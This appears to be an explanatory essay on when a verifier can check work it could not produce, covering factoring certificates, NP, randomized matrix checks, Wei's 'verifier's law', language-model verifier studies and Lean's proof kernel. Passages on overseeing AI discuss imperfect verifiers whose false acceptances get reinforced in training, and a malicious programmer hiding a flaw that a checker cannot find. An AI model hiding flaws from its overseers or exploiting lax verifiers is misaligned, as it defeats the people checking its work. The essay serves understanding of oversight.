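# When a verifier can check work it could not do: proof assistants, unit tests and tasks that need judgement

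## What does it mean to check work without being able to do it?

Verifying a piece of work means deciding whether it is correct, and in some fields a person or program can do this without being able to produce the work. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its language, can pass a proof too long for any mathematician to read. A suite of tests can catch faults in a program that the tester could not have written. But judging a legal brief well seems to need the same skill as writing one well. This difference matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train models by marking their output, and the people who supervise those models may have to judge work beyond their own ability.

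### One number and its two factors

In *The Principles of Science* (1874), the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers, multiplied together, produce 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. In 1889 Charles Busk found that they were 89,681 and 96,079. A reader who could not have found these numbers can still check them by long multiplication.

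| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 89,681 × 9 | 807,129 |
| 89,681 × 70 | 6,277,670 |
| 89,681 × 6,000 | 538,086,000 |
| 89,681 × 90,000 | 8,071,290,000 |
| Sum | 8,616,460,799 |

The reader isn't told how Busk found the numbers and doesn't need to know. He may have searched cleverly, guessed, or copied them from Jevons's notebook. Someone who divides by each prime in turn has to go through more than 8,600 primes before reaching 89,681. The difference between how hard a task is to do and how hard its result is to check is called the *generation-verification gap*. Its size depends on the best known method for doing the task, so it can shrink. Solomon Golomb later factored Jevons's number on a pocket calculator.

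The *generator* is the person or system that produces the work, in this case Busk. The *verifier* is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects it, in this case the reader with a pencil. The *specification* is the statement of what counts as correct, and it needs careful wording even in an example this small. Taken literally, Jevons's question can be answered with 1 and 8,616,460,799, but he plainly meant two whole numbers greater than 1. If he also meant that both must be prime, the reader must do another 125 short divisions, of the smaller number by every prime up to 299 and of the larger by every prime up to 309.

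A verifier can make two kinds of error. One is a *false acceptance*, where it passes work that is wrong. Suppose a reader checks two proposed factors of 8,616,460,799 by comparing only the last digit and the remainder after division by nine. The correct factors are 89,681 and 96,079, but the pair 89,861 and 96,079, with two digits swapped, also passes both tests, though its product is 8,633,755,019. The other error is a *false rejection*, where the verifier fails work that is right. For example, a program that stores the expected answer as the text "89,681 × 96,079" might reject "96,079 × 89,681".

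When an answer is hard to check on its own, the generator can sometimes supply a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes it easy to check. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but he didn't find its factors, so anyone who doubted him had to follow his argument. In 1903, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, Frank Nelson Cole silently worked out the number on a blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 to get the same result. Those two factors are a certificate that the number is not prime. Finding them had taken Cole "three years of Sundays", but checking them took one multiplication. Certificates also exist for less obvious claims. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a short essay, mentions certificates that a number is prime, that a solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible, and that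 a problem has no solution. With such a certificate, a phone might confirm an optimum that a large computer found.

### Cheaper, easier, independent

Checking the factors of Jevons's number has three properties that are easy to confuse. It takes less work than finding them. It also takes less skill, since a schoolchild can multiply. And it is independent of the worker's mistakes, because no slip in Busk's search can carry over into the reader's multiplication. An *independent verifier* in this sense is one whose verdict does not depend on the generator's skill, honesty or particular errors.

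Checking work can take much less time than doing it without taking much less skill. A referee may need only a week to read a proof that took its author three years, but she needs much the same training to follow it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) offers some evidence on which tasks take less skill to check than to do, from experiments in which language models both solved problems and marked solutions. Sudoku, logic puzzles and some mathematics problems were easier for the models to mark, relative to how well they solved them. For another cluster of tasks, the paper concludes that checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, in line with earlier work on factual recall. For example, someone who does not know the capital of Burkina Faso, and has no reference book, would struggle to check a proposed answer.

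Two bookkeepers who add up the same long column separately are in the opposite position. The second spends as long as the first and uses the same arithmetic, so nothing is cheaper or easier. Their agreement still counts for something, because the second never saw the first one's running totals. (It counts for less if both misread the same smudged digit. Independence comes in degrees.)

In many hospitals, a second nurse confirms a dose that a colleague has prepared. This check takes little effort, but it is often not independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observational data by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's words or behaviour had already influenced the second, and these "primed" checks did not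 significantly reduce medication errors. The remedy in the review is for the second nurse to work from the original order and look at the colleague's result only afterwards. AI systems that mark work have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that nine leading language models acting as judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same errors.

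When the work is beyond the checker's own ability, needing little time or effort is the least important of these properties, because a slow or laborious check can still be sound. But the checker can't carry out a check that requires the skill it lacks, and a check that inherits the worker's errors gives unjustified confidence.

### Why AI developers care

Much of the recent interest in this question comes from a training method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely in future. For language models, the reward used to come mainly from a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that second model with a program that compares a final answer with a reference or runs generated code against tests.

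Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name for the last stage of their training recipe, in which the model earns a reward only if a program verifies its answer as correct. The first gains were modest. Their smaller model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the larger one stayed at 93.5%. Gupta and Joshi credit *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, with making the method popular. According to *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* in Science News, the models tried different approaches to mathematics and coding problems and received 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

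The arithmetic that turns those marks into learning is short. For each question the model writes a group of *G* answers, and the verifier gives answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ of 0 or 1. The training algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the model shifts towards what it did in the two right answers. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. The formula uses only the verifier's verdicts, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts is reinforced as strongly as a correct one would be.

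Such errors are common enough to matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two verifiers on 500 answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The first, a rule-based program, wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. For example, it rejected 0.028672, the correct probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, because the reference answer was the equivalent fraction 448/15625. The second, a language model, wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168. At least those 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the language model accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones.

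DeepSeek's own recipe also shows the limits of the approach. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, only on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. It reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages, faults that a check on the final answer does not catch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how, for the finished model, the developers kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and added learned preference rewards once training widened to general use.

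The same problem arises when people oversee AI, even when no training is involved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, optimistically, that people can safely use an AI agent whose workings they do not understand, provided they can feasibly verify what it produced. Its examples of easy verification are protein structures and new proofs. Its warning example is thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could establish its long-term effects. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses handing research over to AI agents, is less optimistic about how often that condition holds, since the tasks most worth delegating tend to be the hardest to verify. Researchers come to understand code by writing it, so those who only receive it must reconstruct the reasoning afterwards, and when tired they will accept whatever looks plausible. The two papers are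 compatible, but both offer arguments rather than measurements.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a blog post of July 2025, turned cases like these into a general claim. Wei, an AI researcher, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

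1. People agree on what a good solution is ("objective truth").
2. Checking one solution takes no more than seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks real quality closely ("low noise").
5. The check can rank solutions to a problem from better to worse, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

He concedes that most benchmarks fail the fifth condition, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal counterpart to the first condition, a proposition that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where users disagree about what is right. This is because a fixed program returns only one verdict on a given answer, so it must contradict some of those users.

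Wei's examples of tasks that are easy to check are sudoku, crosswords, and questions whose answers take a search through hundreds of websites to find but little time to confirm. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) supports the last example. It counted the searches and other tool calls that models needed to solve and to verify such tasks, and found that most were easier to verify, with a gap that widened as the tasks got harder. Wei places some data-processing programs in the middle, along with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where checking often means doing the addition again. His hard cases are an essay full of factual claims, which may take longer to check than to write, and a new diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

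Another of Wei's examples of easy verification is less convincing, because a task's place on his scale depends on its specification. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, and Wei thinks any layperson can quickly verify whether it works. That is true if "works" means that the photographs load. If it also means that the site keeps its users' passwords safe, the same code is much harder to verify. The search study just mentioned gives freedom from security flaws as its example of something hard to verify, since it may take a full audit or exhaustive formal verification.

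Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and so is marking a program with enough test cases. RLVR gets most of its rewards this way, and Gupta and Joshi note that its standard verifiers all depend on a trusted key or test. But somebody had to solve the competition problem before the key could exist, so a program that marks with the key can check work it could not do only because someone else has already done it. Cole's audience could check his factors of 2^67 − 1 without anyone having factored the number before him. For a problem that no one has solved, only a check like theirs is available.

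The law is a practitioner's generalisation, and its "proportional" can't be taken literally because verifiability has no unit. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but he adds that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks and cannot show how AI fares on them. Factoring is also an awkward case. If two 1,000-digit primes are multiplied together, a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. Wei can answer that the task is not "possible to solve", or that it fails his fifth condition because a near miss doesn't count as progress. Small improvements do count in his favourite success, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and tries again.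 It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, where every slightly smaller hexagon is progress. Both replies are fair, but they leave the law better at explaining successes afterwards than at predicting them. It still seems sound as a rule of thumb about where training is likely to go well.

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects the habits of mathematicians and programmers to spread to all other knowledge work, so that documents come with a list of properties that language models have verified: accurate facts, consistent logic and a new central idea. That would require those properties to resemble the ones that proof assistants and tests check. In the factoring case, the specification is indisputable, the result contains everything needed to judge it, a rule can check each step separately, and the verdict does not depend on the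 worker. Which of these features make checking possible in the formal cases, and does a legal brief have them?

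## When is checking easier than solving, and when is it not?

Factoring belongs to NP, a large family of problems for which someone can check a proposed answer quickly. Another is the search for a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Given thirty towns with roads between some of them, a clerk can check a proposed route in a few minutes by confirming that every town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next. Finding a route can take much longer. There are about 4.4 × 10^30 ways to order thirty towns in a ring. Clever methods avoid trying most of them, but on the hardest networks the time that every known method takes grows exponentially with the number of towns.

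### Short certificates

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if it has a checking program *V* that meets the following conditions. For each input *x*, *V* must accept at least one certificate *y* if the true answer is yes, and reject every *y* if it is no. The length of *y* and the running time of *V* must both stay below some fixed power of the length of *x*, such as its square or cube. For the thirty towns, *x* is the map and *y* is the route.

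The second property is what makes *V* an independent verifier, since it has to reject every false certificate, whoever supplied it.

The family P contains the problems that a program can solve without a certificate, in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's length. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with short, quickly checked certificates is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP. It is therefore only a conjecture that finding a route is harder than checking one, though more than fifty years of attempts have failed to produce a quick method.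 Even a proof would only concern the hardest cases as networks grow, and many large networks have a Hamiltonian cycle that is easy to find.

### Checking a product with coin tosses

Some answers need no certificate at all. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product *C* without working out *AB*:

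1. Toss a coin *n* times to get a vector *r*, a column of *n* entries that are each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result, to get *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r* and compare. Accept if the two columns are equal.

Multiplying an *n* × *n* matrix by a vector takes *n*² multiplications, so the three products take about 3*n*². The checker saves work by computing *A*(*Br*), which equals (*AB*)*r*, without computing *AB*.

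If *C* is right, the columns always agree. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The check misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Entry *i* of *Dr* is *d* × *r*ⱼ plus a sum that depends only on the other coins. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two values of *r*ⱼ makes the total zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2.

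To illustrate the bound, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed *C* has 51 in place of 50.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

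Fresh coin tosses for each round halve the bound again. With *n* = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, against a billion for the schoolbook product, and the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576. (Faster ways of multiplying matrices exist, and nobody has proved that multiplication must take longer than the check. This gap, too, is a gap from the best known methods.)

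The bound holds for every wrong *C*, even one designed to deceive, as long as *C* is fixed before *r* is chosen at random. A cheat who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column without being caught. The fixed tests on last digits and remainders in the factoring example have the same weakness. Randomness lets a weak checker check the work of a stronger worker. Interactive proofs extend this idea by letting the checker question the worker.

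### "Here is one" and "there is none"

Programmers can also write a *certifying algorithm*, which outputs, with each answer, a certificate proving that the answer is correct. The proof should be simpler to check than the algorithm is to run or to understand. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and also outputs the numbers 7 and −3. A user can confirm that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The equation shows that any number dividing both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, so no larger common divisor exists. A bug in the program might produce a wrong answer or a bad certificate, but it can't make a wrong answer pass this check, so the user has to trust only the check.

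The second half of that certificate is unusual because it proves that something does not exist, which requires ruling out every candidate. Proving that something exists is often easy because one example is enough, and the definition of NP guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes.

Suppose a delivery company wants a tour of its customers shorter than 1,000 kilometres. A planner who finds one can write it down, and anyone can check it by adding up the distances. If she reports that no such tour exists, she may have no proof that is as easy to check. Some maps do allow an easy proof. If four customers live at the corners of a square with one-kilometre sides, any tour has at least four legs of at least one kilometre each, so none can be shorter than the four kilometres it takes to drive round the square. On an irregular map, this kind of argument usually gives a bound below the length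 of the best tour. Nobody knows a type of short, easily checked proof that works for every map where no shorter tour exists, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

The form of a claim doesn't settle whether it is easy to check, though. Calling a number prime means claiming that no smaller number above 1 divides it, yet every prime has a short certificate. Mathematicians had to discover this kind of certificate, because the definition of a prime doesn't supply it.

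In everyday work, one example can often prove a claim but not its opposite. A tester who reports a bug can give the input that triggers it, and the programmer can run the program and watch it fail, but no single input can show that there are no bugs.

### Wentworth's halting argument

NP can't be used to show that checking is easier than solving in general, because it contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection with an example from outside NP. A program *halts* if it eventually stops. Writing one that halts is trivial, since a single instruction to print a word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly check, for every program it might receive, whether that program halts. Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier comes from people's familiarity with NP problems, and that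 it amounts to saying that checking is easier than solving wherever checking is easy.

His critics reply that the comparison is unfair because it sets producing one program of the generator's choosing against judging all possible programs. Someone who orders a program that halts can accept only programs that plainly halt because they have no loops or recursion, and send everything else back. One critic compares this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require a precise instrument and a decision about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. She will reject some correct work, but that matters little if the generator can easily make something clearer.

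She can also ask for a certificate. Computer Things, a newsletter, points out that a program that halts has one, the number of steps it takes. The checker runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it has stopped. There may be too many steps to run in practice, and a program that never halts has no matching certificate in general. Still, the impossibility in Wentworth's example comes from requiring one checker to judge everything without help from the generator.

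Wentworth answers that the difficulty comes back when an adversary chooses the instance. Someone can multiply two secret primes of 1,000 digits each and claim that the result has exactly two prime factors. Making the number takes seconds, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm the claim from the number alone. A checker who insists on seeing the primes can easily confirm it. With a long computer program, however, she may not know what to ask for. A malicious programmer can hide a single flaw anywhere in the program, so she has to check all of it, and he will send her the code most likely to fool her.

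The critics' best response is to have a second expert, or another AI system, search for the flaw and point to it, so that the checker only has to confirm a "here is one" claim. If the flaw is a security hole, the expert can demonstrate the attack. One critic looked at winning entries from a contest for innocent-looking code with malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. Wentworth objects that such a search would not turn up flaws too subtle for anyone to recognise. The critic replies that difficulty comes in degrees, so if such flaws were common, we should also find flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and he hasn't seen them.

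The critics are right that a buyer who sets the terms can often avoid the impossible cases, and the halting problem does not stop her. Their method for hidden flaws is weaker than it looks, because it confirms flaws one at a time and cannot show that none remain. After confirming ten flaws and seeing them repaired, the checker still needs either a certificate that there is no eleventh or some reason to believe that the search would have found one. The two sides also disagree about research, where there is often no attack to demonstrate.

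### What language models show

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect a language model to be better at checking than solving on reasoning tasks. If a deduction is a path from premises to a conclusion, the solver has to find the whole path, while the checker only has to confirm each step of a given path. The theory does not guarantee this advantage. The argument is an intuition about the task, and it assumes that the checker can judge the steps.

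Hamiltonian cycles are a good test case because each answer is either right or wrong. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained *reward models*, which score answers, from the small language model Pythia-1B. Each training example contained a network and two orderings of its points, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle, and the models were trained to score that one higher. On new networks, one type of reward model ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly and a second type 99.3%. The second type can also write answers, because its score comes from the language model's own probabilities. When the researchers had it write Hamiltonian cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

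The mathematics explains how both results can hold. The second type of reward model gives answer *y* to problem *x* the score

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

where π is the model's probability of writing *y* after training, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a positive constant. The score depends on how much the probability has changed. Suppose that a correct cycle starts with a probability of 10^−20 and training multiplies it by 2.7, while the probabilities of the wrong orderings stay about the same. The correct cycle now scores about β higher than the wrong ones, so the model ranks it first, but it would practically never write it. Razin and colleagues prove the general version. A model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even though its chance of writing a correct answer has grown by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β).

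So a learned verifier can work without the generator's skill. But the experiment used a favourable task. A few lines of ordinary code can check any proposed cycle without error, and picking the better of two orderings is easier than deciding whether a single one is correct.

Competition mathematics is harder to check, because no such code exists for a proof in ordinary prose. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, took 80 recent problems from ten competitions and collected solutions from three of that year's leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They failed any step that relied on an earlier mistake, and passed 1,080 in total. Each model then marked its own solutions. For each solution, the researchers compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share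 on which its marks agreed with the experts' (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher for all three models on all but a few problems, which Pandit and colleagues take as some reason for optimism that a verifier need not be as capable as the generator.

A verification rate above the solve rate shows that the models did better than a marker who approves every step without reading it. Such a marker would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that are right, so their verification rate would equal the solve rate. A higher rate therefore doesn't show that the models could check proofs they couldn't have written.

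Many of the 29 verifiers in the study approved almost every step. The scores for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones, or roughly 700 of 780. GPT-5 did far better, averaging 86.5% across correct and incorrect steps. Verifiers that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher, and the researchers suggest that checking may require some solving ability. The mistakes that verifiers missed were often gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a general claim for only a single input, and another open model passed the step without comment. Models that reasoned at greater length before marking did better, but taking a majority vote among up to sixteen quick readings by the same model made almost no difference.

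Factual recall allows a tighter experiment, because researchers can control what a model has seen. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of these facts, then asked each model either to supply the answer or to say whether a proposed answer was correct. Early in training, the models could judge proposed answers well above chance but could supply almost none themselves. In most models, this gap closed as training went on. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to supply answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

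They also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. Most of the false versions were near misses, such as an index value that was wrong by up to 2%. The table shows averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Supplies the right answer | Accepts a right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Average of the two checks |
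|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The study calls the difference between the first and last columns the gap, which is 0.28 for GPT 5.4. But a coin toss scores 0.50 in the last column and close to zero in the first. Suppose a model knew 45% of the facts and tossed a coin about the rest. Its average on the two checks would be 0.45 + 0.55/2, or about 0.73, which is what GPT 5.4 scored. The same calculation gives 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, within 0.01 of their actual scores. On these averages, the better models show no sign of checking facts they couldn't have supplied. GPT 5.4 nano does worse than the coin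 toss, yet it has the largest reported gap, 0.39.

Checking is easier than recalling for facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 supplied the right score half the time, accepted right scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. If it had known half the scores and guessed on the rest, it would have averaged 75% on these checks, but it averaged 84%. If two people disagree about such a score and one of them is right, a model asked about each proposal separately will accept the right one and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), provided that its two verdicts are independent.

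Even there, the check draws on the same training data as the answer and inherits the faults of that data. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on changed versions of the invented facts, the models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones too. Using a second model as the checker only partly solves this problem. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share index values more than three times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

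The gap between checking and solving can also vanish or reverse. It vanishes for facts that are very common in the training data, because models can both supply and check them. Davidson and colleagues think this explains why Song and colleagues earlier found no gap for one family of models on a standard set of factual questions. They also cite West and colleagues' work on a "generative AI paradox", in which models produce good work that they can't reliably judge.

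*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models are better at judging whether a given answer is acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers. A marking program that relied on a model's list would therefore reject any correct answer the model had left out. But the paper also discusses an earlier finding of the reverse in software testing, where models were better at writing *test oracles*, the part of a test that supplies the expected result, than at telling which of the oracles they were given were correct. The paper attributes this to the fact that writing an oracle took only a single assertion, while judging meant dealing with code from elsewhere. This is a small example of Wentworth's asymmetry, because a writer can choose an assertion that is easy to get right, while a judge has to assess the oracles it is given.

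## How can a proof assistant check a proof that no one can read?

Expert referees and language models can easily miss a gap in a proof written in ordinary prose. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales decided that a machine would have to check the proof, and his team spent 2003 to 2014 rewriting it for a proof assistant. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

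### From statement to kernel

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users begin with a *formal statement*, the theorem written in Lean's language. A person, a search program or an AI system then looks for a proof. People usually work with *tactics*, instructions such as "split this goal into two" or "simplify both sides". Lean runs the tactics to build a *proof object*, a complete record of the argument in a much more rigid language. The *kernel*, a small part of the software, then checks every step of the proof object against a fixed set of rules.

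Here is a three-line proof that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. The sign ∧ means "and", and `h` is the name of the assumption.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The first tactic splits the goal *q* ∧ *p* into two smaller goals, *q* and *p*. The next line proves *q* from the right half of the assumption, and the last line proves *p* from the left half. Lean turns the three lines into this proof object:

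```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel receives only the proof object. It takes it apart and works out what each piece proves.

| Piece | What it proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | *p* ∧ *q* | assumption of the theorem |
| `h.right` | *q* | right half of a proof of *p* ∧ *q* |
| `h.left` | *p* | left half of the same proof |
| `And.intro h.right h.left` | *q* ∧ *p* | `And.intro` joins two proofs, in the order given |

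The last row matches the formal statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had produced `And.intro h.left h.right` instead, the kernel would work out that this proves *p* ∧ *q*, compare that with *q* ∧ *p*, and reject it. The two are logically equivalent, but the kernel can't exchange them without a proof. Other steps need calculation. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel computes both sides from the definition of addition and confirms that they are the same number.

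The kernel checks only the proof object that the search produces, so nobody has to trust the search. A tactic can contain bugs, and an AI system can guess a thousand times before it finds something that works. The kernel can also check a proof without the idea behind it, because each check involves only one step and the earlier results that step relies on. A proof with ten million steps therefore takes longer to check than a proof with ten, but checking it requires no more mathematical skill.

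For a long time the obstacle was the cost of writing formal proofs. Hales's team averaged about 25,000 lines per work-year. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Hales reports that it ran to 13 million lines generated in 11 days. (AI systems write at length. After a company called Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, pruning cut them to about 200,000.)

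### Proofs as programs

Lean can check proofs this way because it treats a proof as a program. In programming, a *type* is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or pieces of text, and many languages use types to catch mistakes like multiplying a number by a name. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating every statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type.

A proof of *p* ∧ *q* is a pair, a proof of *p* followed by a proof of *q*. A proof of "if *p* then *q*" is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. The proof object above is a function of this kind, which takes a pair and swaps its halves. A false statement is a type that has no values, as long as the rules are consistent. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has the type its author gave it, which compilers for ordinary programming languages have done for decades.

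A finite check can cover infinitely many cases. A proof that every whole number *n* has some property is a function that takes *n* and returns a proof for that *n*. The kernel checks the function once and doesn't have to try it on any particular number.

Lean uses a system of rules called the calculus of inductive constructions, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory as the foundation of their subject. As reassurance, Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a system of this kind, and a version of that system back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets.

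### Keeping the trusted part small

Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh designed a proof assistant called LCF in the 1970s. LCF had a data type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions could create a value of that type. One such function might take the theorems "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*", and return the theorem "*q*". Anyone could write elaborate programs to search for proofs, but those programs could obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. A bug in a search program could make it fail or run for ever, but it could not produce a false theorem unless the kernel was faulty too. HOL Light, the proof assistant used for most of Hales's formal proof, has the same design.

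An LCF kernel checks each step as the search makes it and need not keep a record, so someone who doubts the result generally has to run the proof again in the same system. The *de Bruijn criterion* requires a proof assistant to produce a proof object that a small separate program can check. A sceptic can then write her own checker and verify the proof without relying on the original software. The proof object is a certificate, like Cole's two factors, though it is rarely short. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who started the proof assistant Automath in the 1960s.

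Lean meets the criterion because it can export a proof to a file for other programs to check. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena. Lean's developers recommend running several of them on an important proof, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that using one computer to check another's work is circular. The article replies that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, which allows cross-checking, and that an AI model is statistical while a kernel is completely literal. Both points help, but two literal programs can share a mistake. The better reply is that the kernel independently determines what every piece of the proof proves, whoever or whatever wrote it.

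### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The *zeta function* takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other point where it equals zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers deviate from their average distribution by only a limited amount. Mathematicians have proved many later theorems by assuming he was right.

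On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work, in which Alpöge steered the search and Claude proposed and developed arguments. In a four-page note quoted by Mint (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, to which more than 700 people have contributed. Reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

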